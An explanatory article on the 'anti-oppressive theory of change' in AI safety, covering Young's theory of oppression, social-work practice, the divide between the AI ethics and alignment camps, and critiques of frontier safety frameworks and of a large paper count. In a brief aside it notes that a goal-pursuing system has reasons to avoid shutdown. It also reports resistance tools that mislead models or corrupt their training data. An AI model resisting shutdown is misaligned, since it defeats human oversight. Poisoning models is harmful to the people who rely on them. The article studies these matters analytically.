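# The anti-oppressive theory of change in AI safety, its defenders and its critics

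## What a theory of change is and what makes one anti-oppressive

An anti-oppressive theory of change in AI safety is the view that AI becomes safer when the groups it harms gain power over how people build, govern and study it, and when the structures that keep those groups subordinate are dismantled. AI safety is the research and policy field that deals mainly with severe harm from highly capable AI systems, though some authors use the term for all harm from AI. No organised school in the field appears to use the name "anti-oppressive theory of change". The view draws on political philosophy, social work, campaign planning and the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. People who argue for one part of it often don't argue for the others.

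### Theories of change

A theory of change is an account of how particular actions should lead, step by step, to a desired outcome, together with the assumptions each step needs. Suppose some parents want fewer children to be injured by cars outside a primary school. Their inputs are a little money and a volunteer. The council paints a crossing, the volunteer stands at it every morning, drivers slow down, children cross there instead of between parked vans, and injuries fall. This assumes that drivers slow for a person in a bright jacket, that children will walk an extra forty metres to the crossing, and that the injuries happen on this road. If most of them happen on the main road behind the school, the parents could carry out every step of the plan and still prevent few injuries.

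Evaluators of social programmes developed the method because such plans tended to leave their assumptions unstated. Carol Weiss, an evaluation researcher, argued in 1995 that this was a key reason why complex programmes are so hard to evaluate, according to Learning for Sustainability's *Using a theory of change (ToC) to better understand your program*. TASO, an English charity that studies access to higher education, says the method took its full form in the 1990s at a roundtable on community change at the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. In the Aspen Institute's guide, planners name the early and intermediate results that must come before the long-term one. Taplin, Clark and colleagues (2013) describe how planners set the long-term goal, work backwards through the conditions it requires, and attach their activities to that chain. The claim that AI becomes safer once marginalised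 groups hold more power needs the same treatment, because it depends on several intermediate steps and any of them could fail.

### Oppression without an oppressor

In everyday speech, oppression means tyranny by a ruler or a conquering army. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, an essay first published in the 1980s, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014) traced a broader meaning to the American left of the 1960s and 1970s. In this sense, oppression is lasting, structural disadvantage that institutions and norms impose on a social group, whether or not anyone intends it. It can persist in a well-meaning liberal society through stereotypes, bureaucratic rules and markets, kept going by people who are "simply doing their jobs or living their lives".

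Individual prejudice differs from structural oppression because it is a fact about a person. If a loan officer turns immigrants down because he dislikes them, the bank can dismiss him. But suppose a bank trains a model on thirty years of its own lending, in a city where immigrants rarely got loans and so rarely built up a credit record. The model may well give immigrants low scores even if nobody at the bank dislikes them, and new engineers using the same data would get much the same scores. Young concluded that new rulers or a few new laws cannot end structural oppression, because the major economic, political and cultural institutions keep reproducing it. She did not deny that individuals also do deliberate harm, or that some groups benefit from the oppression of others and have an interest in maintaining it.

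Young found no single set of criteria that fits every oppressed group, so she treated oppression as a family of five conditions. (The AI examples here are not hers.) *Exploitation* transfers the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another, and a textbook summary from Oxford University Press stresses that for Young it can follow lines of race and gender as well as class. An AI example is the worker in a poor country who labels disturbing images for low pay so that a company elsewhere can sell a cleaner chatbot. *Marginalisation* shuts people out of the labour market and therefore out of much of social life. A CV filter that discards anyone with a long gap in employment does this to people who have been ill or have raised children.

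*Powerlessness* means taking orders and hardly ever giving them. A courier whose shifts, route and rating are set by software, with nobody to argue with, is a pure case. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of research papers from AI safety and AI ethics, lists such algorithmic management among the concerns that belong almost entirely to ethics. *Cultural imperialism* treats a dominant group's experience as the norm and everyone else's as a deviation, as when a moderation system trained mostly on standard American English flags other dialects as abusive. *Violence*, the last of the five, includes living with the knowledge that strangers may attack or humiliate you for belonging to a group. Apps that turn a schoolgirl's photograph into pornography are a new form of that threat.

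The five forms of oppression can overlap, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) points out, and the courier may well be exploited too. *Decolonial AI* (2020) uses the term "algorithmic oppression" for the extension of one group's unjust subordination through automated, data-driven and predictive systems. Its examples come from policing, surveillance and access to government services.

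Whether unfair treatment is oppression, on Young's definition, depends on what counts as a group. The philosopher George Sher objected that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so special concern for race or sex is favouritism. Young answered that members of a social group share an identity, a history and a social status, while people with the same eye colour share only an attribute. The distinction matters for AI because a statistical model sorts people into whatever sets predict best, such as tenants who pay their rent after midnight. A landlord's software may treat those tenants unfairly, but Young would not call this oppression unless the set corresponds to a social group.

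Her definition is also very wide. The groups she starts from include women, Black and Spanish-speaking Americans, American Indians, Jews, Arabs, Asians, gay men and lesbians, old people, disabled people and the working class, who make up most of the US population. She declined to rank any form of oppression above the others, and she noted that the same person can be privileged in one respect and oppressed in another. Anyone planning to shift power to the oppressed therefore still has to decide which of them get it and in what order, and Young's account gives little help.

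### From social work to campaign planning

Anti-oppressive practice is an approach from social work that examines power imbalances, including the practitioner's own, and tries to remove them. In Britain it grew out of anti-racism. *Black History Month*, a timeline of race in British social work, begins in the post-war decades, when the profession viewed Black lives as deficient and aimed at assimilation. It then covers the multiculturalism of the 1970s and the fiercely political anti-racism of the 1980s and 1990s. *Anti-racist social work*, a chapter written from a Black perspective, says anti-racist policy became fashionable in local government after the uprisings of 1981, but emphasizes that Black workers had been fighting racism in factories and streets since the 1960s.

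In 1989 CCETSW, the council that oversaw British social work training, wrote anti-racism into the rules for its diploma, in a document known as Paper 30. Opponents attacked it, and the book that contains the chapter *CCETSW's anti-racist initiative* (2022) has another chapter on the backlash. *From ridicule to institutionalization* (McLaughlin, 2005) accepts that the criticism was at times vitriolic and affected policy, but disputes that it amounted to a backlash. Over the 1990s the broader term "anti-oppressive" became common, which covered sex, class, disability and sexuality as well as race. In Canada it became an umbrella term for radical, structural, feminist and anti-racist approaches.

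*Is “Good Social Work” Anti-Oppressive Practice?* (Schmid and Morgenshtern, 2024) describes how a social worker should apply the approach. She examines her own position and looks for ways she has reinforced her power over clients. She shares decisions with clients about both their own cases and the agency's policies. She connects people who have the same problem so that they can press for change together. She also intervenes as little as possible, since intervention can itself be oppressive.

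Schmid and Morgenshtern report that critics call the approach morally simplistic and politically naive. They add that clients seem to have had little part in writing the theory, even though the method is about sharing power. They answer the charge of naivety by pointing to restrictive workplaces and to practitioners who are not ready for the work. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a theory of change should include assumptions about the places where people will apply it, and a method that fails in ordinary workplaces is missing a step. McLaughlin, by contrast, worries about the approach's success. He argues that once the British state had adopted it, it no longer challenged the state, and social workers used it to enforce new moral codes on people who received welfare.

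The idea reached computing in 2014, when the computer scientists Thomas Smyth and Jill Dimond proposed "anti-oppressive design". According to *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), they distinguished social service, which helps oppressed people without removing the cause of their trouble, from social change, and urged technologists to admit when a remedy without technology would work better.

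Campaigners use the same vocabulary, though they may not have got it from social workers. *Anti-oppression*, an entry in Beautiful Trouble's collection of activist methods, credits two American organisations, the Highlander Center and the People's Institute for Survival and Beyond. It deals mostly with how activists treat one another, including who cooks and who takes notes. The approach has also reached charity consultancy. *Anti-oppressive principles*, from NCVO, a British body for voluntary organisations, commits NCVO's consultants to asking who is "not in the room".

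*Why Anti-Oppression?* explicitly connects anti-oppression with theories of change. It is a set of exercises from the Mobilisation Lab (MobLab), an organisation that supports campaigners. The document criticises campaigns that cast communities as victims for outsiders to save, and holds that a good theory of change must address root causes. In the first exercise, planners ask how each of racism, sexism, homophobia, ableism and class inequality appears in the problem. Another exercise sorts the barriers people face into ideological, interpersonal, internalised and institutional ones.

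These questions could lead to a different plan for the school crossing. The planners would first ask which children get hurt. They might find that most live in the cheap flats along the main road, where the council sends its lorries and few parents can come to a meeting at four in the afternoon. Those parents would join the planning. Instead of a painted crossing, they might want the lorries moved and a seat on the committee that decides the routes. The goal would still be fewer injuries, but the plan for reaching it would now include a lasting change in who makes decisions. Whether this would prevent more injuries is an empirical question, and MobLab offers no evidence that campaigns do better with its exercises than without them.

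### Where the phrase comes from

The closest match for the full phrase comes from the software firm Civic Hacker (2022), which describes "Anti-Oppressive technologies" as a theory of change for its own work. Jurnell Cockhren, an engineer, started the company in 2012, and it supports social movements, according to Digital Equity Bible Study's profile *Jurnell Cockhren*. The firm's statement of the idea concerns digital access, fluency in mathematics and shared decisions over the web, and does not mention AI. Following a law dictionary, the firm defines oppression as a public officer's abuse of discretionary authority with an improper motive. This is nearly the opposite of Young's meaning, because it requires a culprit and a bad intention. There is no evidence that the firm coined the phrase or that anyone in AI borrowed it from the firm.

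As of October 2026, searches of the web and a large archive of scientific preprints found no use of the phrase "anti-oppressive theory of change" in AI safety. The searches covered only titles and short extracts and excluded the news, so an obscure use could exist. Related work is easier to find. An essay from the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, starts from the premise that ethical failure in AI is mainly a problem of power, belief and timing. It argues that collective action is the best way to change systems, especially action by "those closest to harm". *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, by Agnew, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), develops a theory of tools that shift power to the people whom oppressive systems affect. Both works share premises with an anti-oppressive theory of change, but that does not mean their authors subscribe to it.

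### AI safety and AI ethics as two camps

Some definitions of AI safety would exclude such a position from the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. The paper finds this conception as old as the phrase "AI safety" but argues against so sharp a boundary. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is an earlier example of drawing one. It is a research agenda on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It lists fairness, accountability and transparency under "non-safety issues" of present-day AI, though it allows that the ethics of governing far more capable systems could become a matter of survival.

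The two communities also have different origins. AI ethics came out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, while researchers on existential risk formed their own intellectual community outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. Their dispute became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who work on the harms of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected damage the industry was already doing.

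*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) starts from this exchange and describes the two stereotypes behind it, which it labels Ethics and Alignment. In these caricatures, the Ethics camp cares about inequality, bias and the mistreatment of workers, thinks the root problem is social, and regards recent claims about AI as hype. The Alignment camp cares about extinction through misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and thinks the root problem is technical. Ethics accuses Alignment of speaking for humanity though its members come from a narrow and privileged group, and of drawing away money and attention. Alignment complains that Ethics dismisses the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument.

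The three authors call this division a false binary, partly because bias and discrimination may last for decades and loss of control could do serious harm within ten years, which makes "near term" and "long term" poor labels for them. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction also implies that a discriminatory policing system is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policy proposals. *Views on AI aren't binary* adds that many people fit neither camp, including open-source developers, security professionals and much of the world outside the rich countries. Opinions on open models and on the power of AI companies don't divide neatly between the two camps either.

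Bristow and colleagues call the binary false but accept that the two sides disagree. They trace disputes over urgency, money and regulation to one root difference, the probability each side gives to AI that nobody can control. They also find a difference in values. Alignment's research agenda is mainly utilitarian and counts future generations, while that of Ethics gives priority to people "living under conditions of oppression and disadvantage". The two clusters are real, and *Mind the Gap!* (2025) measures a wide gap between them in the research literature. The binary is false because not everyone belongs to one cluster, and people can take up one side's concern without giving up the other's.

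An anti-oppressive theory of change is one example, since it takes its diagnosis from the ethics side and makes a claim about safety. *Views on AI aren't binary* borrows the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. A concept, such as justice, is a general idea that people widely accept in outline, and a conception is one detailed version of it. Hardly anyone opposes safe AI as a concept. Preventing extinction is one conception of it, and shifting power to the people whom AI harms is the core of another.

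## How an anti-oppressive approach is supposed to make AI safer

A conception of AI safety as shifting power to the people whom AI harms needs to explain how that shift would make anyone safer. Nobody appears to have written out the full explanation. The causal chain below is reconstructed from writers who each argue for part of it, and none of them has endorsed the whole. The example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes as a case of historical inequality passing into software. Algorithmic risk assessment disproportionately targeted immigrant families, including many whose dual citizenship linked them to former Dutch colonies.

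1. People build AI inside unequal power relations. The Dutch families didn't commission the risk assessments and couldn't refuse them. This step assumes that the inequality changes what the system does, and not just who profits from it.
2. Those relations decide which harms anyone notices. An office that pays for a fraud detector will count the fraud it misses, and may never count the honest parents it accuses. The assumption is that institutions measure what matters to the people in charge, and that a harm nobody measures tends to continue.
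3. The affected groups know of harms that the builders miss. A parent who receives a wrongful demand knows about it at once, and her neighbours may tell her that it keeps happening to families like hers. This assumes that such knowledge is accurate enough to act on, and that a statistical audit would not have turned up the same thing.
4. Giving those groups power changes the goals, tests and deployment of AI. With a veto, the families might have demanded a limit on false accusations before the office switched the system on. The step assumes that the present holders of power will give some up or lose it, and that the new holders will use it to correct the system.
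5. Fewer and smaller harms follow, up to the gravest. It is easy to believe that there would have been fewer wrongful demands. But the step also covers catastrophes from highly capable AI, and there it assumes that catastrophes share causes with ordinary injustice, such as builders who answer to nobody.

Evidence about who builds AI today, which harms get noticed and who knows about them can't settle predictions about what would happen once power shifted. Someone could accept all the claims about the present and still conclude that the Dutch authorities needed a better auditor rather than a shift in power.

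Long chains are also fragile. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But even if the chain broke just before the step that prevents the gravest harms, the earlier steps would still mean that fewer families faced false accusations.

Different authors support different links. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that company safety policies determine which tests researchers build, and that these tests shape which research gets funded and published. It also tries to measure the result by surveying 69,290 conference papers. Agnew and colleagues focus on the transfer of power itself.

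The claim about the gravest harms could mean that less oppression lowers the chance of a disaster such as human extinction. It could also mean that some harm to oppressed groups is already catastrophic, so that reducing it prevents catastrophe by definition. Silva mostly argues for the second reading, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that the modern West takes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, to stand for humanity. If Wynter is right, the events AI safety researchers recognise as catastrophes will mainly be those that would affect him. This is a serious argument about what "catastrophe" should cover, but a separate causal argument is needed to show that a less racist company would be better at keeping control of its models.

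### Starting from actual injustice

The philosophical basis for starting with power is nonideal theory, which owes much to the political philosopher Charles Mills. Ideal theorists of justice first describe a just society, with reasonable people and decent institutions, and treat real injustice as a departure from it. Mills complained in 2005 that in practice this meant "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". He argued that such theory leaves out domination and exploitation, and that it appeals most to people whose lives already resemble the ideal, because they notice the least conflict between it and their own experience.

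Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, used ideal theory to explain why AI ethics was flourishing as a scholarly discipline while the industry it studied got no better. Estrada thought the evidence supported a cynical explanation, that companies fund ethics conferences for appearances, but offered ideal theory as a kinder one. A philosopher and an engineer who meet at a conference can agree that fairness is a virtue and start building a measure of it much more easily than they can agree on what fairness requires in a particular hospital. Abstraction also lets scholars avoid some awkward questions about the companies that pay for the conference.

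Estrada's main example is the research on algorithmic fairness, which Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton had already criticised for neglecting injustices, distorting harms and giving little practical guidance. In the earlier case of the bank whose lending model gives immigrants low scores, an ideal theorist might reason that a fair bank in a fair city would approve equal shares of immigrants and natives, and adjust the model until the shares match. A nonideal theorist would ask why immigrants have so little credit history and who could change that. She might find that the loans offered to them have ruinous interest rates, so equal approval would make things worse.

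Estrada was writing about AI ethics, and was glad that it had mostly outgrown its "early awkward obsession with superintelligence scenarios". Applying the same criticism to AI safety is a small further step. Alignment theorists often start from an idealised agent with a single goal and speak of "human values" as though there were only one set. A nonideal approach would start from the company that trains the model, the workers who rate its answers and the people it will be used on.

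This approach has drawbacks. Estrada accepts that idealisation is useful in some contexts, and a simplified agent can reveal problems that would arise whoever was in charge. For instance, a system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Nonideal theory also depends heavily on facts about past injustices, and few of these bear on a harm without precedent. Mills's criticism is a good reason to distrust a model of AI development that leaves out power, but a weaker reason to distrust one that leaves out history because the event it describes has no precedent.

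### Where campaigners apply pressure

People who want to change who controls AI disagree about how to do it. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Consolidation of Power, and (Resisting) the Political Order*, Salzano, Johnston and colleagues looked for theories of change in how 53 non-profits describe themselves. They did the study for the RhetAI Coalition, which sets research challenges on AI and rhetoric. They hoped to find a shared anti-racist and liberatory outlook, the opposite of what Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym covers seven overlapping movements that Gebru and Torres regard as heirs of eugenics, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

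The researchers began with organisations they knew, searched the web for more, and dropped any that were for-profit or purely academic. Between August and November 2025 they downloaded each organisation's "About Us" page, and at least two researchers reviewed each organisation. They sorted the organisations by where each one locates the problem and its solution, and some fitted more than one category.

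Some organisations see the problem as technical. Data for Black Lives, which claims a network of more than 20,000 scientists and activists, wants better data practices, and the Design Justice Network wants design processes that put marginalised people at the centre. The study also puts the groups that think AI can't be fixed and its development must stop in this category, because they too see the technology as the problem.

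Other organisations seek change through government. AI Now, a policy institute, works against commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission invited AI Now's leaders to advise on AI. SUPERRR, another of the 53, takes a feminist approach to digital policy.

Other groups try to change public opinion. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute teaches people about AI in the hope that informed citizens will demand better. No Tech for ICE, a campaign supported by the Latino organisation Mijente, wants technology companies to stop working with US immigration enforcement. It organises tech workers and students, exposes what the companies do and makes demands of particular firms.

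Salzano and colleagues conclude that all these groups care about the means by which people develop, regulate and come to understand AI, whereas the industry's boosters tend to think a glorious future justifies whatever leads to it. As stated, the finding is a little thin, because any organisation with a strategy cares about means in some sense, and the researchers acknowledge that looking for theories of change led them towards it. The more interesting idea is that a good result can be objectionable because of who imposed it. An anti-oppressive theory of change depends on this idea, because a company that eliminated bias on its own initiative would keep the power to bring it back.

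The researchers also raise a worry about their own conclusion. Critics on the left already complain that liberals get stuck on procedure while their opponents ignore the rules and get what they want. The same could happen to organisations that take this approach, and a movement that analyses systems without describing an attractive alternative may not win many people over. The researchers ask how such organisations can build power of their own while staying committed to process, and answer that the shared commitment could hold a broad coalition together and help it describe the future it wants. That may be true, but it does not explain how the coalition would gain leverage over a company that ignores it.

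The study supports only limited conclusions. It covers only English-language websites and draws on "About Us" pages, which organisations write to promote themselves. The search terms included "progressive AI organizations" and "TESCREAL", which favour one kind of group. Yet the list contains a World Economic Forum centre, two United Nations bodies and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the 53 organisations are not a sample of anti-oppressive ones. The study also does not report how many of them favour each approach.

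### Reform, resistance and refusal

The Design Justice Network wants people to build technology differently, while No Tech for ICE wants to keep it from certain people. Both aim at the same injustice, but unlike reform, refusal doesn't require developers to cooperate. Agnew and colleagues base a test on this difference. They ask whose consent a remedy needs, because people who benefit from a harm can block any remedy that requires their agreement.

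Most of the usual tools of AI ethics need the consent of someone other than the people harmed. Designers have to follow ethics guidelines, and owners have to act on audits. Regulation needs a government, which companies lobby and which may not help refugees or people living under a dictatorship. Inviting the public to take part in design has a similar weakness when the company starts the process, sets its limits and makes the final decision. Of the twelve kinds of tool that Agnew and colleagues rate, just five need only the consent of the people harmed: organising, critique, privacy technology, inputs designed to mislead a model, and "data leverage", which includes withholding data from companies or corrupting it.

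Agnew and colleagues use "resistance" to mean more than refusal. They put more weight on subverting a technology and adapting it to local needs, because few people can opt out of the systems that score and watch them. They point out that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed looms in the 1800s, objected only to machines that drove down wages by producing worse cloth. They add that the British government responded by making loom-smashing a capital crime and executing 60 to 70 people.

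Resistance is attractive as part of the causal chain because it doesn't depend on the powerful agreeing to share power. But it works mainly for people whose data the system uses or about whom it makes decisions. An artist can alter her pictures so that a model can't learn her style, but someone whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack by an AI system on another continent has no comparable tool. The available means against harms of that kind are reform of the companies and refusal on a scale that only governments can enforce, such as a ban.

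Resistance can also conflict with safety in the narrower sense, because anyone who can realign a model to local values can also realign it to worse ones. Agnew and colleagues accept that people might use such tools to hide crimes or undermine beneficial uses of AI. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because it stops a small elite from deciding how everyone uses the technology. That position is reasonable for a face-recognition camera but much harder to hold for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

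Scholars reject AI outright less often than activists do. Estrada observed that AI ethicists tend to like technology and seldom argue for prohibition except in narrow cases. The people who want to halt AI development altogether include many who worry about extinction, which makes them unlikely allies of activists who reject AI on anti-oppressive grounds.

### Two attempts to rewrite alignment

Developers commonly align a language model by paying people to rate its answers and then training it towards the answers they prefer. Zhang and Lu object that this treats preferences as neutral inputs to be added together, although unequal conditions helped to form them. If 100 people rate a joke about a regional accent, and the ten who have that accent find it insulting while the other 90 find it harmless, the average rating will favour the joke, even though the process looks democratic.

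They propose "relational pluriversal alignment" instead. ("Pluriversal" comes from decolonial thought and refers to many ways of knowing instead of a single universal one.) It rests on three commitments:

- Affectedness should count for more than representation. The people most exposed to a system's harms should help to shape it and be able to contest what it does, so the ten raters with the accent would get more say.
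- Position should count for more than identity. A well-paid programmer and an insecurely employed content moderator may live in the same city and share a nationality, but they stand in very different relations to AI. Zhang and Lu therefore distrust schemes that poll "Global South users" as a single bloc.
- Solidarity should replace the adding up of preferences. The bond they have in mind joins people in different places who face the same risk, such as the contractors in Kenya whom OpenAI's suppliers reportedly paid less than two dollars an hour to sort through disturbing text.

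The focus on position improves on simpler demands for diversity because it gives a reason for choosing one person over another. But the proposal leaves open how much extra weight exposure should carry, who measures it, and what happens when two exposed groups want opposite things, so engineers would have to devise the procedure themselves. Zhang and Lu describe the proposal as more a critical lens than a design blueprint, and their short conceptual paper contains no experiment.

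A cruder but more specific proposal, for anti-racist alignment, comes from a forum post that the site's moderators rejected, so it has little standing in the field. Its author wants every set of training ratings to include a record of who supplied them and who was missing. Minority preferences would come with a veto, and training would stop if marginalised groups reported that the system treated them as disposable. Oversight boards would be representative of the population a model affects, and communities could trigger an emergency shutdown. The author accepts that these measures would slow development.

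Vetoes at least give the affected groups real power, which Zhang and Lu's commitments do not guarantee, but they leave open who may cast a veto on behalf of millions of people. The post's larger mistake is to interpret the fear of AI systems with broad, unintended goals as a fear of losing white dominance. Most researchers who worry about misalignment are worried about a goal that nobody of any race chose, and a more representative panel of raters would not necessarily prevent that.

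### What would change in a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. The developer names a few capabilities it fears, tests new models for them and sets thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or a delayed release. According to Silva, who relies on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, these frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, so a model could disadvantage Black applicants for housing or jobs on a large scale without setting off any safeguard. Silva names two exceptions, from NVIDIA and Cohere, but although both companies discuss discrimination, neither has quite such a trigger.

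NVIDIA makes the chips that most AI runs on. The version of its framework that applied from August 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), lists "at-scale discrimination" among four hazards that frontier models may present. Silva reports that this hazard escalates to mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, but the document ties that review to a model's risk class. The committee has to approve the assessment of any model in the top class, which includes frontier models because they have a wide variety of undefined capabilities. A frontier model would therefore go to the committee even if it had never discriminated against anybody. The criteria for the class are intended use, capability and autonomy, so evidence of discrimination would not by itself move another model into it. NVIDIA also stated that it had no frontier models in development.

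NVIDIA's method of scoring hazards gives slow harms low marks:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A hazard with the highest mark on every factor scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. If the same hazard builds up gradually, its mark for onset drops from 2 to 0.5 and the total falls to 40. If it is also "localized" instead of random, its mark for predictability drops to 0.5 as well, and the total falls to 25. A hiring model that steadily reduces one group's chances of getting a job is gradual and, on a natural reading, localized, so it would get both lower marks. This scoring makes sense for machinery, where sudden random faults are the hardest to catch, but the formula has no term for how many people a harm reaches or how badly it hurts them.

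Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, gives discrimination much more attention in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*. The first potential harm it assesses comes from a model that summarises CVs for hiring managers, and it rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high. The possible harms even include a model refusing to summarise CVs in other languages more often than English ones. But Cohere considers a model fit to launch when evaluations show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. If the last version's summaries led to interviews for 50 of every 100 candidates with local degrees and 35 of every 100 equally good candidates with foreign ones, a new version with the same record would show no regression.

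Cohere also reached this position by setting aside catastrophic risks, whose study it describes as methodologically immature. In announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) said it was "not focused on speculative risks". So neither company has set a threshold for discrimination alongside thresholds for catastrophe.

For the CV model, an anti-oppressive framework would first change who writes the document. Cohere's chief scientist has final authority over releases, and the company's customers can run their own tests. The job applicants are not customers and have no formal role, although Cohere did ask researchers at two civil society organisations to review its framework. Under an anti-oppressive approach, applicants' groups, and perhaps the workers who label the training data, would help draft the framework.

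They would probably want a separate threshold for discrimination. They might require each group's interview rate to be at least 80% of the rate for equally qualified candidates in any other group. In the example the ratio is 35 to 50, or 70%, so the model would fail regardless of how its predecessor performed.

The applicants' knowledge would then change what engineers test. Engineers who look for bias often swap the names on otherwise identical CVs. People who have applied for forty jobs and heard nothing may suspect that something else is counting against them, such as a two-year gap spent caring for a parent. They could be wrong, but engineers can easily test the suspicion once somebody has raised it.

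Power matters most when the model fails. The company now decides what to do, but under the new arrangement the applicants' representatives could delay the release, demand a repair, or decide that nobody should sell the model for hiring. That last decision would be a refusal made within a process of reform. The arrangement would work only if the company could not dissolve the panel once it became expensive, and if employers could not buy a worse model from a competitor.

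The result would plausibly be fewer unfair rejections, which anyone with the interview data could check. The effect on the gravest harms is less direct, because a test of CV summaries doesn't measure whether a model can help to build a weapon. The best argument for a connection is that a panel with the right to block a release over discrimination might also block one over a danger that the company, under pressure from its rivals, would prefer to overlook. To do so, the panel would need technical staff, access to the company's test results, and members who cared about dangers they had never experienced.

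The frameworks fall short even on the dangers they already cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found their frameworks deficient. This could be a reason to fix the existing triggers before adding more. A defender of the anti-oppressive view would answer that the frameworks leave out some dangers and handle others poorly because each company writes its own rules and then judges whether it has followed them.

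## The evidence that AI safety research leaves some people's harms out

One claim in the theory's causal chain is that unequal power decides which harms anyone notices. If that is true of AI safety research, the harms missing from its published papers should be those that fall on people with little power. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro tried to check this by counting papers. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Oduro works at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Other researchers have studied who works with whom in the field, how it recruits and pays people, and where its ideas came from.

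### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of the 69,290 main papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four large machine-learning conferences accounted for 76.5% of the papers, three language-processing conferences for 21.1%, and three conferences on ethics and society for 2.5%.

A DeepSeek model assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability (which includes explaining the outputs of narrower models), and everything else in machine learning. It kept 8,374 papers as possible ethics or safety research. Another DeepSeek model reread those abstracts and removed the papers for which ethics or safety was a side issue. For the remaining 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, it recorded the methods, the harms mentioned and the treatment of race.

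Silva and Oduro expected that research on racial harm would be absent from the conferences where safety papers appear, that safety researchers would measure models and seldom study people, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias even when a safety technique had caused it. They said which results would have contradicted each expectation and conclude that all three held.

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 papers in 2025, or 6.4%. It overtook ethics research, whose share stayed between 5% and 7%. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, only about as fast as ethics research as a whole.

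| Share of papers that… | Safety (2,182) | Ethics (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| mention race at all | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

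Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and also applies it to bias. The other draws on Indigenous thought in an argument about controlling very advanced AI.

Several papers in the collection show that safety researchers' own tools can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These tools include filters for toxic language, methods for making models less offensive, and alignment training. All of these papers present the problem as one of ethics rather than safety, so someone who read only the safety papers would learn how to build such a filter but might not learn that it can silence these users.

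### How much follows from the definitions

The main objection to the study is that its sorting rules produce part of the result. Each paper could belong to only one class. The definition of ethics includes discrimination, while the definition of safety covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A further rule assigns papers on social bias in language models to ethics unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Papers about discrimination therefore tend to be counted as ethics, which leaves few of them in the safety class.

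Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction". They chose a narrow definition of safety because it matches the one that companies' frontier safety frameworks are based on. To answer this objection, they rely on three measures that they say don't depend on the class labels.

One of these measures, how often safety papers mention race, plainly depends on the labels, because the rules already exclude most papers about racial bias from the safety class.

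Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three use the vocabulary of safety to describe the harm, either alone or together with that of ethics. A model coded this vocabulary separately from the paper's class, but its instructions included that class and the definitions of ethics and safety, so its coding was hardly independent of them.

The remaining measure, where people publish research on race, holds up best. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers, which is 8.1% of all the papers they accepted. The language conferences published 85, or 0.6%, and the machine-learning conferences published 30, or less than 0.1%. But the machine-learning figure covers all research at those conferences, not just safety research. Ethics papers there seldom focus on race either, and at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest, almost half of them are about privacy. Reviewers who like benchmarks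 and distrust interviews could produce this pattern whatever safety researchers think about race.

The size of the gap depends on the rule for classifying papers about bias in language models. About 79 of the race-focused papers study language models or other generative systems, and nearly all of them are classed as ethics. By a rough calculation, if they all counted as safety, race-focused papers would make up about 3.5% of safety research and 4.2% of ethics research, so the gap would almost close. This recoding is extreme, and a consistent version would also move papers about gender and other biases in the same models, which would lower the race-focused share of safety research again. Still, the gap is weak evidence by itself if a different rule can shrink it this much.

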